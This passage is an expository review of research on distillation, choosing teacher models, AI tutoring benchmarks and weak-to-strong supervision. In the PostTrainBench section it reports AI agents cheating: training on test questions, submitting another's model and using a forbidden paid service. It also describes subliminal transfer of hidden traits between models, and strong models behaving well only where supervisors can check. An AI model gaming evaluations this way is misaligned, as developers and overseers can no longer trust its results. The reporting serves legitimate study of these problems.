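For Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, the question was whether the expectation holds in the pretraining of language models. They trained 24 teachers, in four sizes and on six amounts of text, and used each to teach a student with 1.7 billion parameters. The student always trained on 50 billion tokens. For each teacher, Lu and Liu tried six values of α and kept the best. The table shows the student's average improvement on 15 benchmarks, relative to the same student trained without a teacher:

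| Teacher's training text (tokens) | 0.7 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 3.8 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.8% | +0.9% |
| 30 billion | +1.3% | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
| 50 billion | +0.7% | +1.5% | +3.4% | +3.2% |
| 80 billion | +0.9% | +1.8% | +3.6% | +3.9% |
| 100 billion | +0.7% | +1.9% | +3.3% | +3.2% |
| 300 billion | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

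Some teachers improved a student that was already better than they were. The smallest teacher, when trained on 30 billion tokens, answered 37.8 per cent of the benchmark questions correctly, compared with 40.1 per cent for the student on its own, but it still improved the student by 1.3 per cent. A teacher of the same design and size as the student, trained on the same amount of text from a different random seed, improved it by 1.5 per cent. A likely reason is that a weak model can still rate "cup" as a better guess than "giraffe". The student can learn this without copying too many of the teacher's mistakes as long as most of the weight stays on the actual text, which is consistent with weak teachers working best with a low α.

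The teacher that was largest and trained on the most text scored highest of the 24 on the benchmarks, at 46.6 per cent. It improved the student by less than a teacher of the student's own size trained on the same amount of text, and by less than an equally large teacher trained on a tenth as much. But the student still did better with it than with no teacher.

The differences among the good teachers are small. An improvement of 4.3 per cent on a score of about 40 is less than two percentage points. Benchmark scores are also noisy, and keeping the best of six values of α slightly inflates every teacher's result. A less noisy measure, how well the student predicts kinds of text it did not train on, gives some support to the pattern. With the largest teachers, the student's improvement on this measure peaked at 8.9 per cent and then fell to 7.2 per cent as the teacher's training text grew from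 100 to 300 billion tokens.

Lu and Liu also report that a model of the student's size scored 41.9 per cent after training alone on 80 billion tokens instead of 50 billion, about the same as the student with the best teacher. That teacher had trained on 300 billion tokens, so this kind of distillation is worthwhile mainly when a suitable teacher already exists.

A weak teacher can also make its student worse. When teachers and students all trained on 50 billion tokens, every smaller teacher made an 8-billion-parameter student worse at predicting text like its training data, and the smallest teacher slightly lowered the student's benchmark accuracy.

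*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a set of small models built by the French company Mistral. The company compared Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters, with the larger and much more capable Mistral Medium 3 as teachers for pretraining a student with 14 billion parameters. The smaller teacher consistently produced the better student, even though the comparison ignored the extra computing that the larger one needs. In post-training, however, the students benefited from the more capable teacher.

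Mistral's pretraining comparison favours the smaller teacher, Mistral Small 3.1, in one respect. The company made the student by pruning that model, which means removing the parts that seem to matter least, so the student already resembled this teacher before training began. *Ministral 3* gives no figures for post-training and does not explain why the order reversed. The reversal is not a general rule, because other developers' models sometimes learn less from stronger teachers in post-training too.

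### How well the examples fit the student

The widest comparison in post-training comes from Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*. Eleven teachers each wrote long, step-by-step solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems. Five students, which had been through pretraining only, then learned to imitate each teacher's solutions in turn. The researchers repeated the whole process three times and tested the students on four sets of mathematics problems. These are the average scores for six of the teachers:

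| Teacher (parameters) | Teacher's own score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) | 91.1 | 28.1 | 29.6 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 77.1 |
| Qwen-3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 22.0 | 26.4 | 45.0 | 53.4 | 71.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 15.2 | 22.9 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 66.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 27.1 | 33.0 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 77.4 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14 billion) | 72.7 | 14.5 | 18.2 | 35.2 | 40.2 | 54.1 |
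| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 28.2 | 33.3 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 76.8 |

QwQ-32B taught four of the five students better than DeepSeek-R1, a model about twenty times its size, though in one case by only 0.3 points. It taught all five better than the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model did. A teacher with 4 billion parameters did about as well as QwQ-32B.

A teacher's own score was a poor predictor of its students' average score. The correlation was about 0.45 across all eleven teachers, and about 0.1 without Phi-4, which was a weak solver and the worst teacher. Eleven teachers are too few to estimate either correlation precisely. They were also all fairly strong, with scores between 71 and 92, and this narrow range may have weakened the correlation.

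Most of the best teachers are Qwen models, and so are four of the five students. Sharing a model family with the student probably helps, but it cannot fully explain the results, because the largest Qwen teacher did worse than all four smaller Qwen teachers with every student, and the Llama student also learned most from a Qwen model.

Yang and colleagues think the missing factor is how well a teacher's solutions fit the student. A student learns little from a solution it could easily have written itself, but it also has trouble learning from one full of steps it would never generate. As in Goldman and Kearns's theory, the best examples depend on the learner.

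To measure fit, the researchers have the student read a teacher's solution and record two numbers for each token. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave the token, so it is high for unlikely tokens. Rank is the token's place in the student's order of preference, with 1 for its favourite. These three invented tokens show how the numbers combine:

| The teacher's token | Student's probability | Surprisal | Rank | Rank ÷ surprisal |
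|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own first choice | 50% | 0.69 | 1 | 1.4 |
| A less likely choice near the top of its list | 10% | 2.30 | 2 | 0.9 |
| A token it would hardly consider | 0.1% | 6.91 | 50 | 7.2 |

The middle token has the lowest ratio because the student gives it a low probability but still ranks it high among the possible tokens. For a whole solution, the measure is the sum of the tokens' ranks divided by the sum of their surprisals, and a lower value means a better fit.

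Surprisal alone did not identify the best teacher. Of six teachers compared for Qwen-2.5-7B, Magistral-Small wrote solutions with the lowest surprisal for the student and GPT-OSS-20B wrote those with the highest, but the student did better with a teacher in between. The new ratio ranked teachers in nearly the right order for each student, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 between fit and the student's final score. Yang and colleagues chose the formula partly by looking at these same results, so the correlation may overstate how well it works. They also used the ratio to choose teachers and individual solutions before training, and report that it beat other selection methods for all five students.

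The ratio doesn't measure whether a solution is correct. It can help a developer choose among competent teachers, but a wrong solution that is fluent and familiar might score very well.

### Training a model to teach

Yang and colleagues used teachers that had been trained to solve problems but not to explain them. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) trained a model specifically to teach. It receives a problem and its solution, and must write an explanation that leads from one to the other. The researchers reason that a good human teacher can work from existing solutions without having to discover every theorem unaided.

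One of their examples is to find the range of the function x⁴ + 4x² + 4 when x is zero or greater. The answer is every number from 4 upwards. A useful explanation might be that the expression equals 4 when x is zero and grows as x does.

A separate student model then reads the problem and the explanation, and the teacher's reward depends on the student's reaction:

reward = (how likely the student finds the solution) − λ × (how implausible the student finds the explanation)

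The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. To compute the first term, the researchers take the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to each token of the correct solution after reading the explanation. They average these logarithms and add a multiple of the lowest one. The average alone could hide a serious failure. If a solution has 20 tokens and the student is certain of 19 but gives the crucial one only a 10 per cent chance, the average is −0.12, close to the perfect score of zero, while the lowest value is −2.3.

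A teacher with only this reward could cheat by writing "the answer is every number from 4 upwards", which makes the solution very likely but teaches nothing. The second term penalises this by comparing two sets of probabilities for each token of the explanation: the teacher's, which take account of the solution, and the student's, which do not. A bare statement of the answer would be likely under the teacher's probabilities and unlikely under the student's, so the penalty would be large. The researchers again combine the average with the worst value, so that a single leap of logic still counts in a long explanation. This keeps each step close to what the student might have produced next, much as Yang and colleagues' ratio favours tokens near the top of the student's list.

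The teacher had 7 billion parameters and trained on about 17,000 problems in mathematics and programming. New students then learned from its explanations of the same problems. Cetin and colleagues compared them with students from earlier projects, which had learned from solutions by much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 after developers had filtered and tidied them. The table gives average scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions. The rival in it is a series of students called Bespoke:

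| Student | Score before training | Examples | Bespoke | Taught by the 7-billion-parameter teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 39.2% | 1,000 | 42.4% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 39.2% | 17,000 | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.2% | 1,000 | 65.6% | 71.4% |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.2% | 17,000 | 71.5% | 73.2% |

The small teacher did better in every comparison, but the gap of 1.8 points in the last row could easily be luck, because one of the three tests has only 30 problems and a single problem on it moves the average by more than a point. The gaps of 5 to 6 points with 1,000 examples are more convincing. Another competing model, s1-32B, came closer than Bespoke with 1,000 examples, scoring 69.8 per cent with a technique called budget forcing.

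These results are strong evidence that a good teacher need not be a good solver, if it is given the answers. The teacher's starting model could solve only a tenth of the problems in the 30-problem test, whereas DeepSeek-R1 solved about four-fifths. The larger students also had more than four times as many parameters as their teacher. But unlike the old teachers, the new one was given the solutions and was also trained on feedback from a student, and the comparison with Bespoke does not show how much each difference contributed. The method also needs problems with known solutions, so it does not show how a weak model could teach what nobody yet knows.

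### Agents that run the whole training process

A developer who trains a model also has to find data, choose a method, fix broken code and decide when to stop. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents, which are language models that work through long tasks by running programs and searching the web, can do all of this. Each agent was given a small model fresh from pretraining and had ten hours on one powerful graphics processor to improve the model's score on a benchmark. It did this for every combination of four models and seven benchmarks, or 28 assignments in all. It could use any method, as long as it did not train on the test questions or hand in a different model.

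The best agent when the paper came out in March 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares the models it trained with the developers' official versions. It also includes the original models with no further training, which received a few worked examples along with each question:

| Benchmark | Untrained, with examples | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
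| Calling software functions | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| School mathematics | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Programming | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Health advice | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Weighted average | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

The untrained models averaged only 7.5 per cent without worked examples, so the agent's training roughly tripled their score. But much of that improvement probably came from teaching them to answer in the right format, which can be done with a few examples and no training. Except in function calling, the models the agent trained were hardly better than untrained models given examples, and in programming they were clearly worse.

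The agents can hardly have lacked skill at the tasks themselves. They can certainly do school mathematics, yet none raised the small models' average score on it above 56 per cent. Time and computing power limited them, since official post-training takes thousands of processor-hours, but that is not the whole explanation, because many agents stopped well before their ten hours were up. Nearly all relied on training the small models to imitate examples, and only Claude models tried reinforcement learning.

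Agents sometimes beat professional developers on narrow targets. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 per cent on function calling, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. The agent had only this task to train for, while Google had to make its model useful for many purposes.

Agents also cheated. Some trained their models on the test questions, occasionally after disguising them, and one submitted a finished model that someone else had trained. Another used a paid service to generate training data hours after noting in its reasoning that the rules forbade this. Rank and colleagues used a language model to look for violations and gave offending runs the untrained model's score, but they acknowledge that this check can be wrong.

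Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent, also broke the rules most often, with 12 violations in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding loopholes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is a counterexample, since it came second with 21.6 per cent and had no violations. Cheating matters more here than in an ordinary test because a model trained on the test questions appears to have learned the skill.

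Scores rose quickly in the months before the paper. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, reached 17.1 per cent, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2. The newest OpenAI model tested, GPT-5.4, scored 20.2 per cent. Developers have released considerably more capable models since then, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

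### Traits that nobody meant to teach

Student models can also acquire traits from a teacher that are unrelated to the training data. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect and called it subliminal learning. They trained students on number sequences or code written by a teacher with some trait, such as a preference for a particular animal. The students acquired the trait even after the researchers had filtered out references to it.

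In those experiments the student imitated text that the teacher had written. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, October 2026) showed that a judge's scores are enough to pass on a preference. The students were two small models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. The judge was a copy of the student that had been either told that it loved an animal, such as elephants, or trained to prefer that animal. The student wrote eight lists of invented words, or of numbers such as 4.27, and the judge scored each list by how likely it would have been to write that list. Training then made the student more likely to write the higher-scoring lists. The student never saw anything the judge wrote, and lists containing the animals' names got the lowest score.

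Training shifts a model's preferences for many reasons, so Kim and Choi ran each experiment twice, with judges that preferred different animals, and measured only how far the two resulting students differed. They tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because the lists were unusable. In 17 of the other 46, including some in which the student wrote only numbers, the student's preferences shifted detectably towards its judge's favourite animal. About one of those 17 could be a false alarm at the statistical threshold they used.

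The effects were small. The relative likelihood of the two animals' names typically differed by about 7 per cent between the two students, and in several of the successful cases the animals the students chose did not change measurably.

Kim and Choi traced how the preference passed from judge to student. A judge that favoured an animal gave slightly higher scores to invented words that shared letters with the animal's name. When it scored numbers, it slightly favoured larger or smaller ones, depending on the animal. Rewarding lists with these patterns moved the student towards the animal only if the same parameter changes also made the animal's name more likely. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed only the part of the scores that differed between the two judges.

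Judges from the other model family were also biased, but their bias affected different lists, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from them. A judge from another family may therefore offer some protection against hidden traits as well as shared mistakes. Choosing a teacher involves a tradeoff, because a related model may fit the student better but also pass on more unintended traits.

A preference for elephants is harmless, but Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and in some cases the students' answers shifted in the same direction. Measurements taken before training helped predict which cases these would be. It is less clear how much this would happen with the judges most developers use. A right-or-wrong verdict contains much less information about the judge than a score made from its exact probabilities, so it may pass on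 less of the judge's preferences.

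## Tutoring studies: do models that solve problems also teach them well?

Language models also teach people, usually by talking them through a problem. A model that can solve the problem has an advantage because it can identify the pupil's mistakes. But it can also just give the pupil the answer, which may teach them nothing.

Researchers measure tutoring by rating the tutor's replies, checking whether a simulated student (another language model) gets more answers right, or testing what real people have learned. Raters usually mark a tutor down for revealing the answer, but a simulated student may score higher because of it. A person who later takes a test alone gets no direct help from having been told the answer. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether good solvers make good tutors comes from these differences in how revealing the answer affects the results.

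### Ratings of tutors' replies

Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, had eight models solve school mathematics problems and then write a tutor's next reply to a pupil who had made a mistake. A reward model compared each reply with one by a human teacher. Macina and colleagues had trained it to prefer hints and questions to replies that give the answer away, and it was good at telling expert teachers' replies from novices'. Each model wrote one reply after a short prompt asking it to respond as an experienced teacher, and another after detailed instructions to nudge the pupil and ask guiding questions. These are the results for six of the models:

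| Model | Problems solved | Reply preferred to the teacher's (short prompt) | Reply preferred to the teacher's (detailed prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 64% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 61% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 63% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro (Google's tutoring model) | 94% | 64% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 88% | 6% | 7% |

Macina and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between solving problems and tutoring, but this conclusion depends heavily on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for solving mathematics problems. Across all eight models, the correlation between solving and tutoring is about zero with the short prompt. Without Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it is about 0.3 with the short prompt and about 0.6 with the detailed one. Eight models are too few to estimate any of these correlations well. The three Llama models are easier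 to compare because they come from one developer. The largest solved far more problems than the smallest, but its tutoring score was about the same with the short prompt and only slightly higher with the detailed one.

GPT-4o's score rose from 50 to 82 per cent with detailed instructions. It could already write the kind of reply the benchmark rewards, but often didn't unless told to, much as the tax models could spot contradictions but rarely did unless asked.

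Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver to Tutor*, tested a wider range of tutoring, including setting practice problems and clearing up confusion. They report that leading models do well on tasks with checkable answers, such as solving follow-up problems, but less well at applying teaching principles, such as giving feedback or asking good questions. The two results are hard to compare because the solving score is the share of correct answers, while the teaching score is how often a judge prefers the model's reply to a reference reply. A tutor as good as the reference could get a teaching score of at most 50%.

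Shi and colleagues also used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash both to generate most of the teaching material and to judge the replies. Models they trained on 150,000 similar dialogues scored much higher, but some of that gain may come from learning a style that this judge rates highly.

Human raters avoid this problem. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025), in *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, analysed 2,444 replies that expert tutors, novice tutors and seven models gave to pupils' mistakes in 296 conversations. Annotators had judged whether each reply identified the mistake, showed where it was, gave guidance and made the next step clear. The larger models came close to the experts on average, and the novices scored well below both.

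However, the much smaller Mistral 7B did consistently well on all four criteria, as did Llama 3.1 405B, which is more than fifty times larger. GPT-4 was good at diagnosing mistakes but weaker at telling the pupil what to do next, where the experts had their greatest advantage. The models' replies were also longer and more polite than the experts', and pressed pupils less to check their answers or explain their reasoning. Ratings tended to be higher for replies that pressed pupils in this way and lower for more polite replies.

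The novices could presumably do the elementary and middle-school mathematics in these conversations, so their low scores suggest that responding well to a mistake takes more than being able to solve the problem. But the annotators judged each reply on its own, so a tutor who begins by asking "What was your first step?" earns little credit on these criteria, even if that is the best way to find out what the pupil misunderstood.

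### Simulated students

In *Teach2Eval* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 26 models taught four small student models with 1 to 2 billion parameters each. The student answered a multiple-choice question. The teacher saw the question and the student's answer, but not the options, and gave guidance. The student then tried again. The teacher's score was the rise in the students' accuracy after three rounds of guidance. Scores ranged from 0.9 to 10.1 percentage points.

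The teaching scores on reasoning questions closely matched Chatbot Arena's mathematics ranking, which is based on people's votes on models' answers. The rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. The models' own accuracy on the benchmark's questions correlated less closely with that ranking, at 0.78.

Chatbot Arena ranks models by their answers, not their teaching, so this is evidence that the two skills go together. Zhou and colleagues call the correlation between teaching and solving on their own questions relatively low, but the rank correlation in their published scores for the 26 models is about 0.85, which is high by most standards.

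There were still clear exceptions. Qwen2.5-32B solved the most questions (79.2 per cent), but ten other models taught better. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters solved only 61.9 per cent but raised its students' accuracy by 5.6 points, about as much as Qwen2.5-14B, which solved 76.4 per cent.

*TeachBench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) came to a different conclusion, that teaching is a distinct ability from solving. Its teachers never see the test question. They receive only a list of the topics that it covers, taken from the syllabus of China's university entrance exam, and teach those topics in a conversation of up to 30 turns. The student, Qwen2.5-7B, then answers the question with the conversation still in view. These are some of the results on 166 mathematics questions:

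| What the student received | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.5% | |
| The list of topics | 64.9% | 4.4 points |
| Lessons from a copy of itself | 66.5% | 6.0 points |
| Lessons from GPT-5 | 67.6% | 7.1 points |
| Lessons from Qwen3-235B, the best teacher | 68.2% | 7.6 points |

More than half of the best teacher's gain could have come from the list alone. The best teacher beat a copy of the student by only 1.6 points, or fewer than three of the 166 questions. Much greater skill at solving therefore seems to have added little. But Li, Song and colleagues do not report how well the larger teachers could solve the questions, so they have not directly measured how solving relates to teaching.

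In physics and chemistry, students did worse after lessons than with no help. The list of topics, rather than the teachers, probably caused most of the drop, because it lowered scores on its own. In physics, accuracy fell from 71.9 to 66.7 per cent with the list alone, and adding GPT-5's lessons raised it to 68.9 per cent.

Giving the teacher models worked examples as well as a list of topics made their mathematics lessons less effective than giving them the list alone. The gain from GPT-5's lessons fell from 7.1 to 4.1 points, and the gain from Claude 4 Opus's fell from 7.1 to 2.7. Li, Song and colleagues found that the teachers tended to set the examples as exercises and correct the student's errors instead of explaining the topic.

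The two benchmarks probably disagree mainly because their teachers could help in different ways. A teacher in *Teach2Eval* can work out the answer and tell the student. If every teacher did so and every student copied the answer, a student's final score would equal its teacher's, so the best solvers would be the best teachers. But although Qwen2.5-72B, the best teacher, could solve 79 per cent of the questions, students corrected only 21 per cent of their wrong answers after its first guidance. It must often have withheld the answer or got it wrong, or its students often failed to use it. In *TeachBench*, a teacher that has not seen the question cannot reveal its answer, so being able to solve it matters much less.

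The teachers' range of solving skill also differed between the studies. Those in *Teach2Eval* solved between 56 and 79 per cent of the questions, while most of those in *TeachBench* were leading models that could presumably solve most of a school exam. A narrow range of solving skill would weaken any observed relation between solving and teaching.

### Helping without giving away the answer

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, measured directly how much of a simulated student's success comes with revealed solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning to tutor another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on mathematics problems that the student usually got wrong. After each conversation, the student tried the problem several times, and the tutor received this reward:

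reward = share of the student's answers that are right − λ (only if a judge rejects the conversation)

A model judge rejects conversations in which the tutor gives away the solution or is unhelpful, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the student gets 90 per cent of its answers right after being told the solution, a penalty of 0.5 cuts the reward from 0.9 to 0.4. The tutor would then get a higher reward, 0.5, by giving hints that lead to only 50 per cent success.

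The table compares some of the trained tutors with models that had instructions to tutor but no such training:

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.2 points | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.3 points | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 points | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with no penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
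| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Among the untrained tutors, larger models helped the student more, which looks like carry-over from solving to teaching. But the two larger models also leaked more solutions, so it is unclear how much of their advantage came from better teaching. Training without a penalty made the small tutor almost as effective as the 72-billion-parameter one, but the trained tutor gave away the solution in nine out of ten conversations.

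A penalty of 0.5 cut leaks by almost three-quarters and kept 85 per cent of the student's gain, so the trade-off is far from one-for-one. The tutor trained with that penalty also did better on both measures than the untrained model twice its size. But the exact figures are uncertain. A penalty of 1.25 gave better results on both measures than a penalty of 1, which suggests that results vary by chance between training runs.

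Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also found that a model can become a better tutor without becoming a much worse solver. Before training as a tutor, Qwen2.5-7B scored 86.8 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems. Its score fell to 79.5 per cent after training to imitate conversations that the judges had accepted, but only to 86.1 per cent after reinforcement learning. The trade-off that Macina and colleagues describe may therefore depend on how developers train a tutor.

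Even a tutor that never leaks the solution may not teach the student much. The student in these experiments retries the same problem while it can still see the conversation, so it can succeed by following hints that work for no other problem. Some tutors broke the work into steps as small as "2+3=?". A test of learning would require the student to solve a new problem without the conversation. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also note that they have not tried their tutors on real students.

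### What real people learn

Few researchers have measured what people learn from these tutors. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of conversational tutoring, most published between 2022 and August 2026. Seventy-seven assessed teaching quality in some way, but only ten measured human learning, and only one of those ten tested whether it lasted or carried over to new material.

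Adak and colleagues conclude that language models can teach people under the right conditions. In a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025), students learned more from an AI tutor than from active learning in class. The tutor was designed using research into how people learn, so the result does not show that an ordinary chatbot would do as well. Fischer and colleagues (2025) also found that AI tutoring improved learning without reducing how much students read.

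Chung and colleagues (2026) spent five months testing a tutor in high schools that used reinforcement learning to choose each student's next practice problem, based on signs of how the student was doing. On a final exam taken without AI help, these students did better than students who got the problems in a fixed order. The difference came from choosing suitable problems, which requires knowing the student as well as being able to solve the problems.

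Other results were less encouraging. Schmucker and colleagues (2024) built a system in which two AI characters talk a student through a lesson. Students found it more engaging than reading but did not learn significantly more in the short term. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found that students with long-term access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, did not necessarily use it for substantial tutoring. In a separate study, Oreopoulos and colleagues found that immediate success did not always accompany lasting learning, which is a reason to distrust tests taken straight after a lesson.

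These trials provide little evidence about carry-over, because they compare AI tutoring with classes, reading or a different way of organising practice. A test of carry-over would compare tutors that differ in problem-solving skill but follow the same teaching plan. The trials do show that whether a capable model is useful at all can depend on the teaching plan and the student's effort.

### Predicting what students find hard

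Knowing what a pupil will find difficult is part of pedagogical content knowledge, and human experts often lack it. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether 21 models also lack it. Each model received exam questions with their correct answers and predicted how hard students would find them. The researchers compared the predictions with real students' results on American medical licensing questions, English reading questions, and the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, a college admissions test.

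The average rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, ahead of the newer GPT-5 at 0.34. If difficulties follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.44 means picking the harder of two questions about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. The models did better on mathematics (0.41 on average) than on medicine (0.13). More than 90 per cent of the models could solve 70 per cent of the hardest third of the medical questions, so their own mistakes revealed little about what medical students find hard.

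Across the 21 models that Li, Chen and colleagues studied, those better at solving the questions were generally better at predicting their difficulty, with a correlation of about 0.9, even though the paper concludes that high performance often impedes the estimation of difficulty. Much of this correlation comes from weak older models that did both badly. Among the 13 models that solved at least 85 per cent of the questions, it is only about 0.4, and with so few models the true value could be zero. As with schoolteachers, the benefit of knowing the subject seems clearest at low levels of knowledge.

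The models were also poor at imitating weaker students. When Li, Chen and colleagues told them to answer as a student with limited knowledge, the models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-4.1 solved 89.5 per cent of the medical questions normally and 90.6 per cent as a "weak" student. A strong model playing a struggling pupil is therefore a doubtful test of a tutor. *Teach2Eval* avoids this problem by using weak models as students, although they may not make the same mistakes as a child.

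A later study suggests that part of the blind spot is poor calibration, meaning that models misjudge the overall level of difficulty. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked models to label reading and writing questions as easy, medium or hard. GPT-4.1, at its best setting, correctly labelled 43 per cent of the hard questions. GPT-5.4 correctly labelled under 5 per cent of them, and GPT-5 none.

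GPT-5 could still tell harder questions from easier ones to some extent. It labelled every easy question as easy, but gave that label to only 57 per cent of the hard ones and called the rest medium. Its labels had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the true levels, close to GPT-4.1's 0.50 at its default setting. Asking GPT-5 to predict difficulty from a weak student's point of view raised its agreement with the true levels from 0.14 to 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the instruction could improve a model's predictions about weak students even though it could not make models answer like them.

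The best system Wang, Jiao and colleagues tested was a language model much smaller than GPT-4.1, trained on about 1,000 questions of known difficulty. It scored 0.63 for agreement, compared with GPT-4.1's best score of 0.58.

More recent models may also be better at ranking questions by difficulty. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026), Claude Opus 5's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real difficulty of medical licensing questions. GPT-5's ratings had earlier had a correlation of 0.36 on the larger set these questions came from. The difference could be due to the choice of questions or the prompt, so it is only weak evidence of progress. On a separate exam for physician assistants, Claude Opus 5's correlation was 0.49.

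Xiong and colleagues also found that smaller open models were better at comparing two questions than at rating each one separately. A model can pick the harder of two questions without estimating the overall level of difficulty. Combining the comparisons with other information, including the models' own answers, gave results about as good as Claude Opus 5's direct ratings.

A tutor that cannot predict what a student will find hard can still notice the student's mistakes during the lesson and adjust its help. But Adak and colleagues cite a study by Borchers and Shou (2025) in which models' tutoring changed little in response to information about students' errors. Of the 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed, only 14 used an explicit estimate of what the student knew to choose the tutor's next step.

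## Experiments and field reports on supervising other AI systems

Unlike most tutors, people who supervise advanced AI may have less knowledge than the systems they supervise, and so may the AI models that help them. Researchers study this problem by having weak models supervise stronger ones on tasks with known answers, so they can check how well the supervision worked.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

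Weak-to-strong supervision means training a more capable model with labels or feedback from a less capable one. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it as an experimental problem in 2023. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a future system that outperforms them. In their experiments, strong models trained on a weak model's labels usually performed better than the weak model.

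To measure how much better, researchers use the performance gap recovered, or PGR. It compares the student with its weak teacher and with a copy of the student trained on the true answers:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with true answers − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the student would get 80 per cent right if it trained on the true answers. If the student gets 75 per cent right after training on the teacher's labels instead, it has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, a PGR of 0.75. A student that copied all of its teacher's mistakes would score 60 per cent and have a PGR of zero.

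A student model can outperform its teacher because pretraining has already taught it much of what it needs, so the teacher's labels mainly have to show it which task to do. As with other AI feedback, a consistent bias in the labels is likely to do more harm than random mistakes, because the student may learn the bias instead of the task.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two later findings. Charikar and colleagues (2024) linked a student's gain over its teacher to how much the student still disagrees with the teacher's labels after training, which makes sense because a student that agrees with every label can't be better than the teacher. More worryingly, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that strong models behaved as the supervisor wanted on questions the supervisor understood but not on others, which a supervisor would miss if it tested only what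 it understood.

A student model that already outperforms its teacher can get worse by imitating it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the teacher had 1.5 billion parameters and scored 51.3 per cent on a mathematics competition, while the student had 7 billion and scored 56.7 per cent. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities lowered its score to about 50 per cent.

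The teacher had, however, improved a lot through its own reinforcement learning, from 28.5 per cent. Feng and colleagues therefore trained the student on the change in the teacher instead of on the teacher's final behaviour. For each token the student considers, the reward is

log(teacher's probability after its training ÷ teacher's probability before)

If training raised the teacher's probability for a token from 10 to 30 per cent, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the probability was 60 per cent both before and after training, the reward is zero, even though that token is the teacher's most probable one. With this reward, the student's score rose to 63.1 per cent. On the next year's competition, it rose from 40.5 to 48.8 per cent.

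So a weak model can help train a stronger one even when its answers are worse than the stronger model's. But the teacher had learned from problems with known answers, and the change in its behaviour passed on what it had learned from them. The experiment doesn't show that a weak model's own judgement would have been good enough.

### How judging improves with general ability

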